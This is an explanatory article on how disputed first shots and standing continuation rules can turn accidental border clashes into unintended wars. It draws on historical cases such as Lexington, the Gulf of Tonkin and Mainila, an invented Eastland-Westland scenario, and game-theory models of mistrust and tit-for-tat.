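# Disputed First Shots and Rules for Continued Fire in Accidental Escalation

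## How can a disputed first shot lead to an unintended war?

Armed clashes between states can begin in confusion, with a shot at night or a boat that comes too close. If each side then says the other fired first, they have a first-shot dispute. Meanwhile, the shooting may go on under a continuation rule written months earlier. This is a standing order, plan or computer program that keeps force going once a trigger occurs, without anyone making a new decision. The rule's stop condition is the event, limit or command that ends the fire. Accidental escalation becomes a serious worry when a first-shot dispute and a continuation rule combine, because a small clash might then grow into a war that neither government intended.

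Strategists developed much of the vocabulary for this problem during the Cold War to think about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but most of it also applies to a clash between soldiers at two border posts.

### Choice, misjudgement and accident

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study by Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, defines escalation as a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. One side can therefore cross a threshold without knowing it exists.

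Deliberate escalation is the simplest kind. A government takes a step it knows will raise the level of violence, to gain an advantage or send a warning. Germany did this when it turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In the best-known example, the political scientist Barry Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. NATO forces fighting in Europe would have had ordinary military reasons to attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines. Moscow might have seen these attacks as preparation for a nuclear first strike and considered using its own nuclear weapons while it still had them.

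Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a navigation error, a malfunction, or a soldier misunderstanding or ignoring orders. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Only the first bombing was an accident. Morgan and colleagues point out that crises often develop through a mix of mechanisms of escalation in this way.

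A threat that may deter deliberate escalation cannot deter a mistake. The side under fire sees the explosion but has to guess whether it was intended. In *Understanding Escalation*, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) write that an opponent who sees inadvertent escalation will more likely than not presume it was deliberate, especially in a war or an intense crisis. There is little reason to expect an opponent to interpret an accident more charitably.

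### The fear of being second

Crisis stability is high when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. Suppose the first player fears an attack. The second knows this and fears that the first will strike to forestall it. The first can work that out too, which gives it another reason to strike. Schelling called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect.

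A line of algebra shows what one side has to weigh. Let V be the value it puts on continued peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the other side does, with V greater than F and F greater than S. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other side is about to attack. Waiting is worth (1 − p)V + pS, so striking first looks better when

p > (V − F) / (V − S).

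Suppose that peace (V) is worth 0, striking first (F) −60 and being struck first −100. Attacking is then the better choice once p, the probability that the other side will attack, passes 60 per cent. If striking first hardly helps, and F is −90, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. But if the crisis has made even continued peace look bad, so that V is −40 while F stays at −60, the threshold drops to one third. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that the early theorists concentrated on the advantage of the first strike and the perceived likelihood of war, and neglected what states expect from continued peace.

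A shot of unknown origin can change each side's estimate of how likely the other is to attack. If the side that comes under fire takes the shot for the start of an attack, its estimate rises, and the precautions it then takes raise the other side's estimate too.

Restraint also carries a risk, because a commander who holds back to avoid a spiral of mutual fear may encourage an opponent who really is attacking. Jervis contrasts this spiral with a rival account, in which wars start because a state looked too weak to resist, and he cites British conciliation in the 1930s. In the first hour of a clash, a commander has little means of telling whether the opponent is acting out of fear or has chosen to attack.

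### Orders on when to fire

Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. They limit force, but they also permit it and can require it. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a handbook chapter for military lawyers, reproduces the official US definition, which covers the circumstances in which forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement". Public argument tends to treat the rules as limits. When the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained in March 2026 of "stupid rules of engagement", Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responded with a warning about the laws of war.

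The US standing rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released a partly censored text. The rules say that a unit commander always has the "right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede the unit's mission.

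These definitions leave much to the judgement of the commander on the spot. *Rules of Engagement* states that "imminent" need not mean immediate, and that commanders at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent based on the facts they know at the time. The reply may be more intense than the attack, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires. Forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they do not have to. Allies within one coalition often understand self-defence differently, according to the chapter, and two hostile armies are unlikely to agree more closely.

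All this depends on delegated authority, permission given in advance to a subordinate or a machine to use force without asking again. Armies delegate because a unit under attack may have no time to call headquarters, or no working radio. Software may one day hold this authority. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told the reporters that humans remain in charge of every decision.

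Bouchard's Stanford dissertation, *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (1988), distinguishes three levels in a crisis: national leaders, major military commands and the forces on the scene. When leaders delegate decisions, these levels can become "decoupled", meaning that commanders make operational choices their leaders would not have made. Bouchard lists seven causes, including poor communications, ambiguous orders, fast-moving events and unsuitable guidance in standing instructions. Escalation can then build up at the front while the leaders are still trying to settle the crisis peacefully.

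### What a government gains by having been second

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with few exceptions. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The same burst of machine-gun fire can therefore be lawful defence or unlawful aggression, depending on what came before it. Scale also matters because the International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". A government that wants to invoke Article 51 after a border shooting therefore has reason to describe the shooting as large and planned.

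Collective self-defense allows allies to help the victim of an attack but not the attacker. Under some treaties, who attacked can determine whether an ally joins the war. In 1914 German leaders badly wanted Britain to stay out, but the German army's plan sent troops into Belgium, which activated Britain's commitment to defend Belgium.

Domestic opinion also matters. Mazarr and colleagues include domestic political stakes, third-party involvement and human casualties among their 15 factors that raise the risk of escalation. In August 1964 the US Congress authorised force in Vietnam within days of a reported second attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack never took place. The case shows how quickly a legislature can authorise force after a claim that nobody has properly checked, though it does not prove that Congress would have refused without the report.

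### What happened, who did it, and who ordered it

Attribution means establishing the facts behind such a claim, and it involves three separate questions.

The crews of the two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin misread the evidence and spent hours defending their ships against attacks that never happened.

Nobody knows who fired first at Lexington in 1775, where the American Revolutionary War began, but historians are confident that neither commander gave the order. It is therefore possible to know whether a shot was ordered without knowing who fired it.

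When a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis, Washington knew what had happened and whose forces had done it, but could not tell from the wreckage who had ordered it. Jervis reports that a local Soviet officer had acted against Moscow's wishes.

Even full agreement on all three may not settle the first-shot dispute. Two days before the imaginary attack of 1964, there was a real fight. The destroyer *Maddox* fired first at torpedo boats closing at high speed, on the ground that they showed hostile intent, and the boats fired torpedoes. Whether the Americans or the North Vietnamese began the fight depends on whether it started with the first shot or the first threat.

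### A border clash, minute by minute

Two invented states, Eastland and Westland, face each other across a river, with a small post on each bank. Each post has standing orders to return fire if the other fires and to stop when the other stops. Both armies also plan to send a reserve company to any post after twenty minutes of fighting.

At 02:14 an Eastland private fires one round across the river while trying to clear a jammed rifle. The round hits a sandbag. Nobody ordered the shot, and only the private knows he fired it.

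At 02:15 the Westland sergeant, who has seen the flash, opens fire with a machine gun. He needs no permission to do so. This is the first point at which a rule applies, and he has followed it correctly.

At 02:16 the Eastland lieutenant orders his own post to return fire. He was in his bunker and did not hear the single round, so for him the clash began with the machine gun. Each post's orders now require it to keep firing until the other goes silent, so neither can stop first without breaking them. The rules alone would keep both posts firing even if both men suspected a mistake.

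At 02:25 each side sends a report up its chain of command. The Westland post reports that Eastland opened fire and that it is firing back. Eastland's troops report that Westland launched an unprovoked attack. Both reports are honest. The private keeps quiet because he fears a court-martial. The two sides now disagree about who fired first, but that disagreement has not yet caused any shooting.

At 02:35 the reserve plans take effect and trucks leave both garrisons. An Eastland drone spots the Westland column at 02:45. The Eastland brigade commander believes Westland struck first, so the trucks look to him like a second wave. If he knew about the jammed rifle, he would probably take them for a nervous reply to his own side's error. A second wave counts as hostile intent, so his authority to act in self-defence allows him to fire. At 02:50 his mortars hit the road and kill six soldiers.

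The dispute has thus created a new trigger for the rule. Following the rule then makes the dispute harder to settle, because the stray round is lost among thousands of others, some of the witnesses are dead, and Westland has six bodies to show to its public and its allies.

At 03:30 the two foreign ministers speak by telephone. Both want the shooting to end, but each insists that the other side started it and must stop first, so neither sends the order that would override the posts' instructions. In Bouchard's terms, the levels have decoupled, because the ministers are trying to end the fighting while their armies continue it under rules that nobody has withdrawn.

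More than one kind of escalation occurred that night. The private's shot was an accident. The sergeant fired on purpose but expected those on the other bank to understand that he was replying, so his escalation was inadvertent. The mortar fire was deliberate escalation based on a false belief. Morgan and colleagues note that deliberate escalation based on wrong information resembles accidental escalation in some ways.

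### A clash, an escalation and a war

By 02:16 Eastland and Westland are in a clash, an exchange of fire between forces on the spot. By 02:50 the clash has escalated, because the use of mortars and the six deaths cross a threshold that at least Westland considers significant. It would become a war only if at least one government committed its forces to sustained fighting and the other fought back, and both governments can still choose not to.

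Governments often decline to escalate. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that incidents can worsen a crisis but that "truly inadvertent wars are rare". He notes that Washington did not retaliate for the U-2 shootdown, and that Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. Mazarr and colleagues agree that most crises stop well short of the highest level of escalation, but add that a limit, once broken, is hard to restore while the fighting lasts. *Back to the Brink*, a study from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, argues that crises also escalate because not losing becomes an aim in itself, whatever set them off.

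How rare unintended wars are also depends on what counts as one. Lin-Greenberg means wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation. If Eastland's cabinet ordered an offensive at dawn because it sincerely believed Westland had planned the night's events, the war would fall outside his category, even though it started with a jammed rifle.

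## Why do both sides often say that the other fired first?

The Eastland and Westland posts each blamed the other, and both reported honestly, so a first-shot dispute can come from honest error. The two sides may also agree on every event but start the story at different moments, or one side may have fired at a threat and call it defence while the other calls it attack. Sometimes a government is lying. An investigator can often tell these causes apart by looking at exactly where the two accounts differ.

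### Poor evidence

Most witnesses would have struggled to tell who fired first at Lexington at dawn on 19 April 1775. According to Journal of the American Revolution's *Who Shot First* (2014), British light infantry rushed onto the green towards an armed militia company. Men on both sides shouted while their officers tried to restrain them. Then somebody fired a shot, and British soldiers fired a scattered volley without orders.

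*The First Shots on 19 April 1775* (2011), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, reports that two witnesses thought the first shots they heard were from pistols fired by British regulars on horseback. Another post on the blog, *Solomon Brown fired at them*, says the first shot may have been an accidental discharge that the regulars mistook for an attack.

Having many witnesses does little to settle who fired first. Within a week of the fighting, the American side collected 21 sworn statements from 97 people, and PBS notes that every statement blames the British. British officers blamed the Americans in their reports. Dozens of the Lexington men had signed the same two depositions, so an investigator should treat those as two accounts and ask who drafted them.

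The delay in hearing distant gunfire does not explain why witnesses on both sides accuse the other, because it makes witnesses more likely to hear their own side first. At night a witness may have only the sound of the guns to go by. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so it takes two seconds to travel between posts 680 metres apart. If Eastland fires and Westland fires one second later, a listener beside each gun hears that gun first. The Westland listener may then wrongly blame Westland.

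Mismatched clocks cause a similar problem. Suppose one post fires at 02:14 and the other replies at 02:15, but the second post's clock is two minutes slow. The second post will log its reply at 02:13, a minute before the time of the opening shot in the first post's log. The investigator has to find an event that both posts recorded, such as a large explosion, and shift the times in one log until the two entries match.

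The two sides may also be describing different shots. Two posts a few kilometres apart can each correctly report the first round they heard. One of those rounds may have been fired by a smuggler, a local militia, or a soldier who then keeps quiet, like the Eastland private.

When poor evidence causes the disagreement, witnesses on the same side tend to contradict each other, and some of their mistakes support the opponent's account. Better evidence, such as a recording with a reliable timestamp or a bullet hole that shows the direction of fire, may then be enough to end the argument.

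### Where each side starts the story

Two sides can agree on what happened and still dispute who started it, and better recordings will not settle that dispute. The psychotherapists Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson described this situation in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), in a passage that Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation* reproduces. A husband says he withdraws because his wife nags, and she says she nags because he withdraws. Each divides their life together into episodes that begin with the other's behavior.

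They call this the "punctuation" of events, a term from earlier work by Jackson and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In a long exchange, every act is both a reply to the one before and a provocation for the one after, so where an episode begins depends on who is telling it. The book applies the idea to states by citing the philosopher C. E. M. Joad, who wrote in 1939 that each nation arms because its neighbours' weapons look threatening, and that its own new weapons then alarm the neighbours. The argument rests on therapy sessions and analogy, so it shows that two sides can disagree this way but not how often they do.

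An experiment by William Swann and colleagues in 1987 gives the idea some support. *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn't* (Gilbert, 2006) describes how pairs of volunteers played world leaders deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike. They took turns making statements. Afterwards the researchers showed them some of the statements and asked what had come just before and just after each one. The volunteers remembered what had led them to make their own statements, but when shown their partner's, they remembered how they had responded.

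Both habits make it easier to recall the other side provoking one's own side than the reverse. Suppose a clash consists of six acts, with Eastland responsible for 1, 3 and 5 and Westland for 2, 4 and 6. Asked about act 3, an Eastland officer recalls act 2, which caused it. Asked about act 4, he recalls act 5, his own side's response. In both cases he remembers Westland acting and Eastland responding. He less easily recalls the links in which Eastland provokes Westland, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. A Westland officer recalls those links more easily than the ones in which Westland provokes Eastland.

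Gilbert's explanation is that people are always aware of their own reasons but can observe only what others do, not what they think. He gives no figure for the size of the effect, and the volunteers were recalling a conversation that had just ended. A general staff has logs and colleagues to correct its memory, but the people who keep the logs are all on its own side.

The two sides may disagree about where the account should begin. An investigator can detect this by showing both the same chronology and checking whether they accept the entries and object only to the starting date.

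### Why each side thinks the other hit harder

Sides that disagree about who hit first usually also disagree about who hit harder. A side that considers the last blow excessive can treat it as the real start of the fight and everything before it as a scuffle.

Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), tested six pairs of volunteers to see whether people can match the force they receive when they try to. Each person rested their left index finger in a mould, under a small lever attached to a motor. The motor first pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. Each had been told to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions.

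The force rose in every pair, on average by 38 per cent a turn and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. A 38 per cent rise may not feel like much to the person pressing, but eight in a row multiply the original force by about thirteen.

To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their other hand, but came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor. The researchers proposed that the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and filters out part of it. A force that people produce themselves therefore feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

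Gilbert writes that each volunteer in a pair was convinced they had responded with equal force and thought the other was escalating. That is plausible, but the published paper reports only the forces, not what the volunteers believed about each other.

Boaz Keysar and colleagues found a different asymmetry, in how people judge what others do to them. In *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), they report five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept. Some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it away, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. In *How Conflicts Escalate*, Krakovsky quotes Keysar's example that people consider someone who gives them $50 more generous than someone who takes $30 from them, although the second person leaves them with $70.

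The players then swapped roles. They repaid giving equally but responded to taking more selfishly, even when both had left them with the same amount. The taking got worse with each further swap. The takers did not realise how greedy they looked, so the response would have seemed unprovoked to them. Keysar concluded that returning what one took is not enough to undo the damage.

Other researchers have since found that the pattern depends on who is playing. In *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, Americans and Singaporeans responded differently to giving, and the Americans gave more over time. That fits poorly with Keysar's finding that people repay gifts equally.

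### From the laboratory to the army

The mechanism behind the finger experiment's results probably does not apply to border clashes. Most of the error disappeared when people used a joystick, because the hand was no longer producing the force directly. Mortar crews don't produce the force directly either, and they don't feel the explosion they cause on the other bank, so the brain has no sensation to filter out. If armies hit back harder than they were hit, there must be other reasons. They may see their own dead and only guess at the enemy's, or their orders may allow a stronger reply.

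The volunteers also had no enemy and no dispute about the order of events, since a machine had started the exchange. In an army, officers and written rules govern return fire, and they can restrain an angry gunner or require a reluctant one to fire.

Lee, Gelfand and Kashima (2014) had people pass along an account of somebody else's dispute, as in a game of telephone. When the people in the chain supported one party, the account became more one-sided with each retelling, including about who was to blame. A report from a border post also passes through several people loyal to one side before it reaches a minister. But military reports have set formats, with times and grid references, which should slow the distortion, and nobody in the experiment faced punishment for getting the story wrong.

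The experiments show that two parties who sincerely try to match each other can still escalate, and that each can sincerely remember having only replied. An investigator should therefore not take a commander's evident sincerity as a sign that he is right. Experiments with fingers or dollars cannot measure how often this happens in real clashes or how large the effect is there.

### Firing at a threat

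Two governments can agree on who fired the first round and still accuse each other of starting the fight. This happens when rules of engagement, like the American ones, allow forces to fire first at an opponent that demonstrates hostile intent.

A patrol ship's captain might see a fast boat three nautical miles away, heading straight for the ship at 30 knots. At that speed it will arrive in six minutes. The boat ignores a radio warning, and the captain opens fire when it is a mile away. His government says that the attack began when the boat kept coming. The boat's government says that its crew wanted to read the ship's name and that the attack began with the first shell. A perfect video would confirm both accounts, because they differ over which act began the attack. The *Maddox* faced a similar decision in the Gulf of Tonkin.

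The investigator must separately settle what the boat's crew meant to do and what the captain could reasonably have believed with the information he had. The crew's orders and the state of their weapons are good evidence of their intent. The captain may have been justified even if the crew was harmless. At Lexington, the British took the armed men on the green as a challenge, while many of those men would have said they were standing on their own common.

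A side can also try to provoke the first shot. *How to Start a Fight*, a study of fights that bystanders filmed on their phones, describes two men on an American subway train, one of whom keeps saying "Touch me". The researchers read this as an offer that if the other man makes contact, the speaker may hit him and call it self-defence. The other man at first declines. Ships and aircraft can similarly provoke a shot by passing very close or by locking a fire-control radar on a target. If the other side then shoots, the provoker can truthfully say that it was fired on. The investigator should look for earlier passes and for signs that the provoker had prepared its reply before the shot.

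### Lies and staged attacks

On 26 November 1939, shells landed near the Soviet village of Mainila, close to the Finnish border. The Soviet government said that Finnish guns had fired them and caused casualties. It had a non-aggression pact with Finland and needed grounds for breaking it. Finland denied responsibility and proposed a neutral investigation, which the Soviet government refused. On 30 November the Red Army invaded.

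Historians now regard the shelling as a false flag, an attack staged to blame someone else. Much of the evidence existed at the time. Three Finnish observation posts had seen the shells land about 800 metres inside Soviet territory, and border guards had heard the guns on the Soviet side. The Finnish commander, Field Marshal Mannerheim, had ordered his artillery back from the border to prevent incidents, and according to the batteries' war diaries, none of them could reach Mainila. But this evidence came from one side, so outsiders had some reason to be cautious.

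Soviet archives later supported the Finnish account. The private papers of Andrei Zhdanov, a senior party leader, show that the incident was a set-up. The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found no losses in the daily reports of Soviet units in the area. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet side had opened fire, and that people who start a war always claim the other side shot first.

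A government that lies about who fired first acts differently afterwards from one that is honestly mistaken. A government that really believes it is the victim would normally gain from a neutral inquiry, but Moscow refused one after the shelling at Mainila. Refusal alone proves little, since a state may also want to keep foreigners away from its border defences. At Mainila, however, the Finnish guns could not have reached the target, and a Soviet invasion force was ready within four days. Such physical evidence is valuable because it does not depend on anyone's honesty, although forgers can now add AI-made recordings to it.

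Many misleading accounts contain no invented facts. The Massachusetts Provincial Congress published its depositions to convince readers that the army had fired without provocation on a peaceful assembly. As Boston 1775 points out, the depositions contain little about anyone in Lexington resisting. Even if all the witnesses were truthful about what they saw, the collection could still mislead through what its editors left out.

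Governments may also accuse the other side before they know what happened. In an experiment with 200 pairs of people in real conflicts, Chen and Chaudhry (2024) found that people tend to respond to blame with blame. They proposed on a conference poster that an opening accusation implies that the fault lies entirely with the listener, who then wants to correct that. A foreign ministry that has been accused is in the same position. If it says that it is still checking, others may take this for an admission, so it has a reason to make a counter-accusation before its own army has reported.

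## How does not knowing who started it keep a conflict going?

After two governments have accused each other, each still has to decide how to treat the other's next move. If Eastland's commanders knew that their own private had fired the first round, they would see Westland's machine-gun fire as a reply and learn little from it about Westland's plans. Because they don't know, the fire looks like evidence that Westland is aggressive. They fire back, and Westland's commanders then draw the same conclusion about Eastland.

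This is the spiral of mutual fear that Jervis and others described. Their account explains how fighting starts but not why most fighting eventually stops. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) offers a mathematical model that explains both.

### Two groups with short memories

In the model, two groups take turns to act, each time under a new leader. The leader first answers the other group's previous leader, then makes an opening move towards that group's next leader. Each act is either peaceful or hostile. The answer matches what the leader saw, so the interesting choice is the opening move.

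A normal group prefers peace if the other side is peaceful and fighting if the other side fights, which game theorists call a coordination game. A bad group is always hostile. Nobody knows which kind the other group is, but everyone starts with the same estimate, m, of the chance that it is bad.

A peaceful act looks hostile with probability e. The other side may have misread it, or an extremist may have acted against the leader's wishes, as the Eastland private did by accident. The math is the same in both cases. A hostile act never looks peaceful. Leaders see only the other side's latest move, so they know there is a conflict but not when it began or who began it.

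### From one mistake to a spiral

Suppose Eastland's leader makes a peaceful opening move, but Westland's leader sees it as hostile. Either Eastland is bad, which has probability m, or Eastland is normal and its move looked hostile by mistake, which has probability (1 − m)e. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Eastland is bad is now m / (m + (1 − m)e). If m is 0.10 and e is 0.05, that chance rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69, so Westland's leader turns hostile.

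The next Eastland leader sees that hostility and has more to consider. Westland may be bad, or it may be a normal group reacting to an earlier mistake. Since one mistake makes every later leader hostile, a normal group will still look peaceful at time t only if all t moves so far came across correctly. The chance of that is (1 − e)^t, so a normal group looks hostile with probability 1 − (1 − e)^t. The leader at time t who sees a hostile act should therefore believe that the other side is bad with probability

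m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − (1 − e)^t)).

Acemoglu and Wolitzky give this formula in their paper, writing μ₀ for m and π for e. With the same numbers as before, the belief is about 0.69 at t = 1, 0.22 at t = 10 and 0.11 at t = 40, almost back to the original 0.10.

Here t is the number of chances so far for a mistake to set off a conflict. It does not measure how long the fighting has lasted, which no leader knows. After forty chances, two normal groups would probably be fighting anyway, so a leader who sees fighting learns almost nothing about the other side.

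### Why a leader eventually tries peace

A leader will risk a peaceful move once their estimate of the probability q that the other side is bad falls far enough. Suppose a normal group values peace at 1, mutual hostility at 0, and a peaceful move that meets hostility at −2. The peaceful move succeeds with probability 0.95(1 − q), so it beats continued fighting when q is below about 0.30. The estimate is 0.33 at t = 5 and just under 0.30 at t = 6, so the sixth leader makes a peaceful opening move even after seeing a hostile one.

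A normal sixth leader acts peacefully after working out that the conflict probably began by mistake, rather than out of forgiveness or fatigue. If the other group is normal and reads the move correctly, peace returns. Everyone can work out that a normal sixth leader will do this, so the seventh leader is in the same position as the first, and the count starts again.

The spiral depends on not knowing who started it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that if a group learned that it had started the conflict, it would see that the other side's hostility proved nothing, and would return to peace. Leaders tend to fight when they are confident that the other side started it, and tend to be peaceful when they are unsure. By this reasoning, a dispute over the first shot is more dangerous when each government is certain the other fired first than when both admit doubt.

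Fewer mistakes do not help as much as one might expect. With the invented payoffs above and m still at 0.10, the formulas give these results for two groups that are both normal:

| Chance that a peaceful act looks hostile | Belief that the other side is bad, after a hostile signal at t = 1 | Periods between guaranteed attempts at peace | Share of periods in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 6 | 16% |
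| 1% | 92% | 26 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 253 | 12% |

When mistakes are rare, spirals start less often. But each hostile signal is then more alarming, because it is less likely to be a mistake, and the groups take longer to try peace again. The share of time in conflict approaches zero only if the initial mistrust, m, also shrinks.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that spirals between two states that both want security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. He based this on a model with a single encounter. A model with repeated encounters contradicts his conclusion, since such spirals are rare in it but last a long time. Neither model estimates how common these spirals are in reality.

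The six-period rhythm depends on the assumption that leaders can count the periods. If they cannot, each leader who sees hostility tries peace with a fixed probability, about 15 per cent with these numbers, and the cycles become irregular. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that attempts at peace recur when leaders remember any fixed number of past signals or a limited number of old grievances.

### When neither side knows what the other saw

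A longer memory can make a conflict worse. In the handbook chapter *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) examine what happens when each side remembers everything it saw but cannot see what the other side saw.

Suppose Eastland makes a peaceful move in the first round, and Westland misreads it. Westland's belief that Eastland is bad rises to 0.69, so it makes a hostile move in the second round. Eastland knows that Westland may have misread the first round, or that it may itself be misreading the second. Even so, the formula puts Eastland's belief that Westland is bad at 0.53 at t = 2. Peace is worth the risk only up to a belief of 0.30, so Eastland turns hostile in the third round.

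From then on, neither side learns anything from the other's hostility. Westland knows that even a normal Eastland would be hostile by now, and Eastland knows the same about Westland, so the two can fight forever although both would prefer peace. In the version with short memories, a mistake became a more likely explanation as time passed. Here both sides know the trouble started in the first two rounds, and a hundred more rounds of fighting do not make it more likely that it started with a mistake.

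If both sides can see each other's misreadings, two normal groups are certain to settle into peace eventually. Eastland knows that Westland turned hostile because it misread Eastland's first move, so Eastland keeps making peaceful moves until Westland reads one correctly. The error rate is the same as before, so the permanent conflict came from Eastland's ignorance of Westland's error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this ignorance a misunderstanding, to distinguish it from the misperception itself.

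They argue that private errors are more realistic, because after a border skirmish a government rarely knows whether the other government blames a hot-headed lieutenant or a change of strategy. When the ministers of Eastland and Westland spoke by telephone at 03:30, each heard the other's accusation but could not tell whether the other believed it.

The claim that such a conflict is permanent is less trustworthy because the players in this version care only about the current round. A government that also cared about next year might make a peaceful gesture, even if it went unanswered once, to find out whether the other side is normal.

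### Tit-for-tat after one error

The leaders described so far recalculate their beliefs every time they act. Soldiers more often follow a simple rule, and the best known for repeated encounters is tit-for-tat. A player using it starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980.

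The tournaments used the prisoner's dilemma. In its usual form, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim 0. Attacking scores more in any single round whatever the other player does, so only the prospect of later rounds can sustain peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's normal groups, by contrast, have no wish to attack a peaceful neighbour.

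Suppose Eastland and Westland both play tit-for-tat and Eastland attacks once by mistake. In the next round, Westland copies the attack while Eastland copies Westland's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, and each side's average drops from 3 points to 2.5. A second error may end the feud, or it may make both sides attack every round until another error occurs. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the long-run average for two tit-for-tat players who sometimes err as the mean of the four payoffs, which is 2.25 points here.

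The posts in the border clash had orders much like tit-for-tat. Each was to return fire and to stop when the other stopped. Their fire overlapped, so they were already in the state where both attack in every round.

### Generosity and contrition

A generous version of tit-for-tat lets some attacks pass. In one common form, the player ignores one-third of attacks, chosen at random. After a single error, each reprisal then has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered, and peace returns after two reprisals on average. This works the same way whether the first attack was real or imagined, so the players don't need to know which it was.

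The drawback is that a real aggressor can sometimes attack without retaliation. With the payoffs above, a player who always attacks a generous opponent earns 5 points a third of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 2.33. That is still less than the 3 points from peace, so this much generosity does not make aggression worthwhile. Ignoring two-thirds of attacks would raise the aggressor's average to 3.67 and encourage more attacks.

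A contrite player who attacks by mistake accepts one reprisal without answering it. To do this, the player tracks each side's "standing". A side that cooperates has good standing, which it loses by attacking unless it was punishing a side that lacked good standing. The contrite player attacks only when it has good standing and the other side does not.

If both sides are contrite and Eastland attacks by mistake, Eastland loses its standing. Westland strikes back once and keeps its standing because the reprisal was justified. Eastland regains its standing by not retaliating, and both sides cooperate from the next round on. A deliberate aggressor gains nothing from this arrangement.

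Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrition worked even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

When a contrite player errs against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, it accepts the reprisal and the conflict ends. If the tit-for-tat player errs instead, it answers the contrite player's reprisal as if it were a fresh attack, and the feud continues. Contrition can therefore repair a player's own mistakes, but not the other side's unless that side is also contrite, while generosity can repair both.

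### Why contrition fails when the two accounts differ

Wu and Axelrod defined noise as errors in carrying out a choice. When a contrite player makes such an error, both players know it, so they agree on which side is in bad standing. If one side instead misperceives what happened, they no longer agree.

Boerlijst and colleagues trace the consequences round by round. In the version below, both sides are contrite and Westland wrongly believes that Eastland fired in the first round.

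| Round | What happens | Westland's view | Eastland's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody fires | Eastland has attacked | All is quiet |
| 2 | Westland fires | A justified reprisal | An unprovoked attack |
| 3 | Eastland fires | An unprovoked attack | A justified reprisal |
| 4 | Westland fires | A justified reprisal | An unprovoked attack |

Eastland held its fire in the second round, so Westland considers the matter closed and expects peace in the third. But Eastland fires to punish Westland's earlier attack. Both sides follow the contrite rule perfectly, but neither ever believes it has done wrong, so they fall into the same alternating feud as under ordinary tit-for-tat, with the same average of 2.5 points.

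An error in carrying out a choice can have the same effect if the side that made it does not find out. The Eastland private did fire, but his lieutenant did not know. A contrite lieutenant would have accepted a burst of machine-gun fire as fair only if the private had admitted firing, and the private was afraid of a court-martial. An army that wants its units to show contrition therefore has to make it safe for soldiers to report their mistakes.

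Some rules can restore peace without any agreement on who erred. A player using the Pavlov rule cooperates if both sides made the same move in the last round, and attacks otherwise. After a misreading, one side attacks, then both attack, and then both return to peace. But because Pavlov cooperates after any round in which both sides attacked, a determined aggressor can exploit it every second round. Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust. Boerlijst and colleagues propose a modified version, Prudent Pavlov, which withstands both kinds of error. However, it would be hard to recommend to two armies a rule that requires both to attack before peace can return.

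### How far the models fit states

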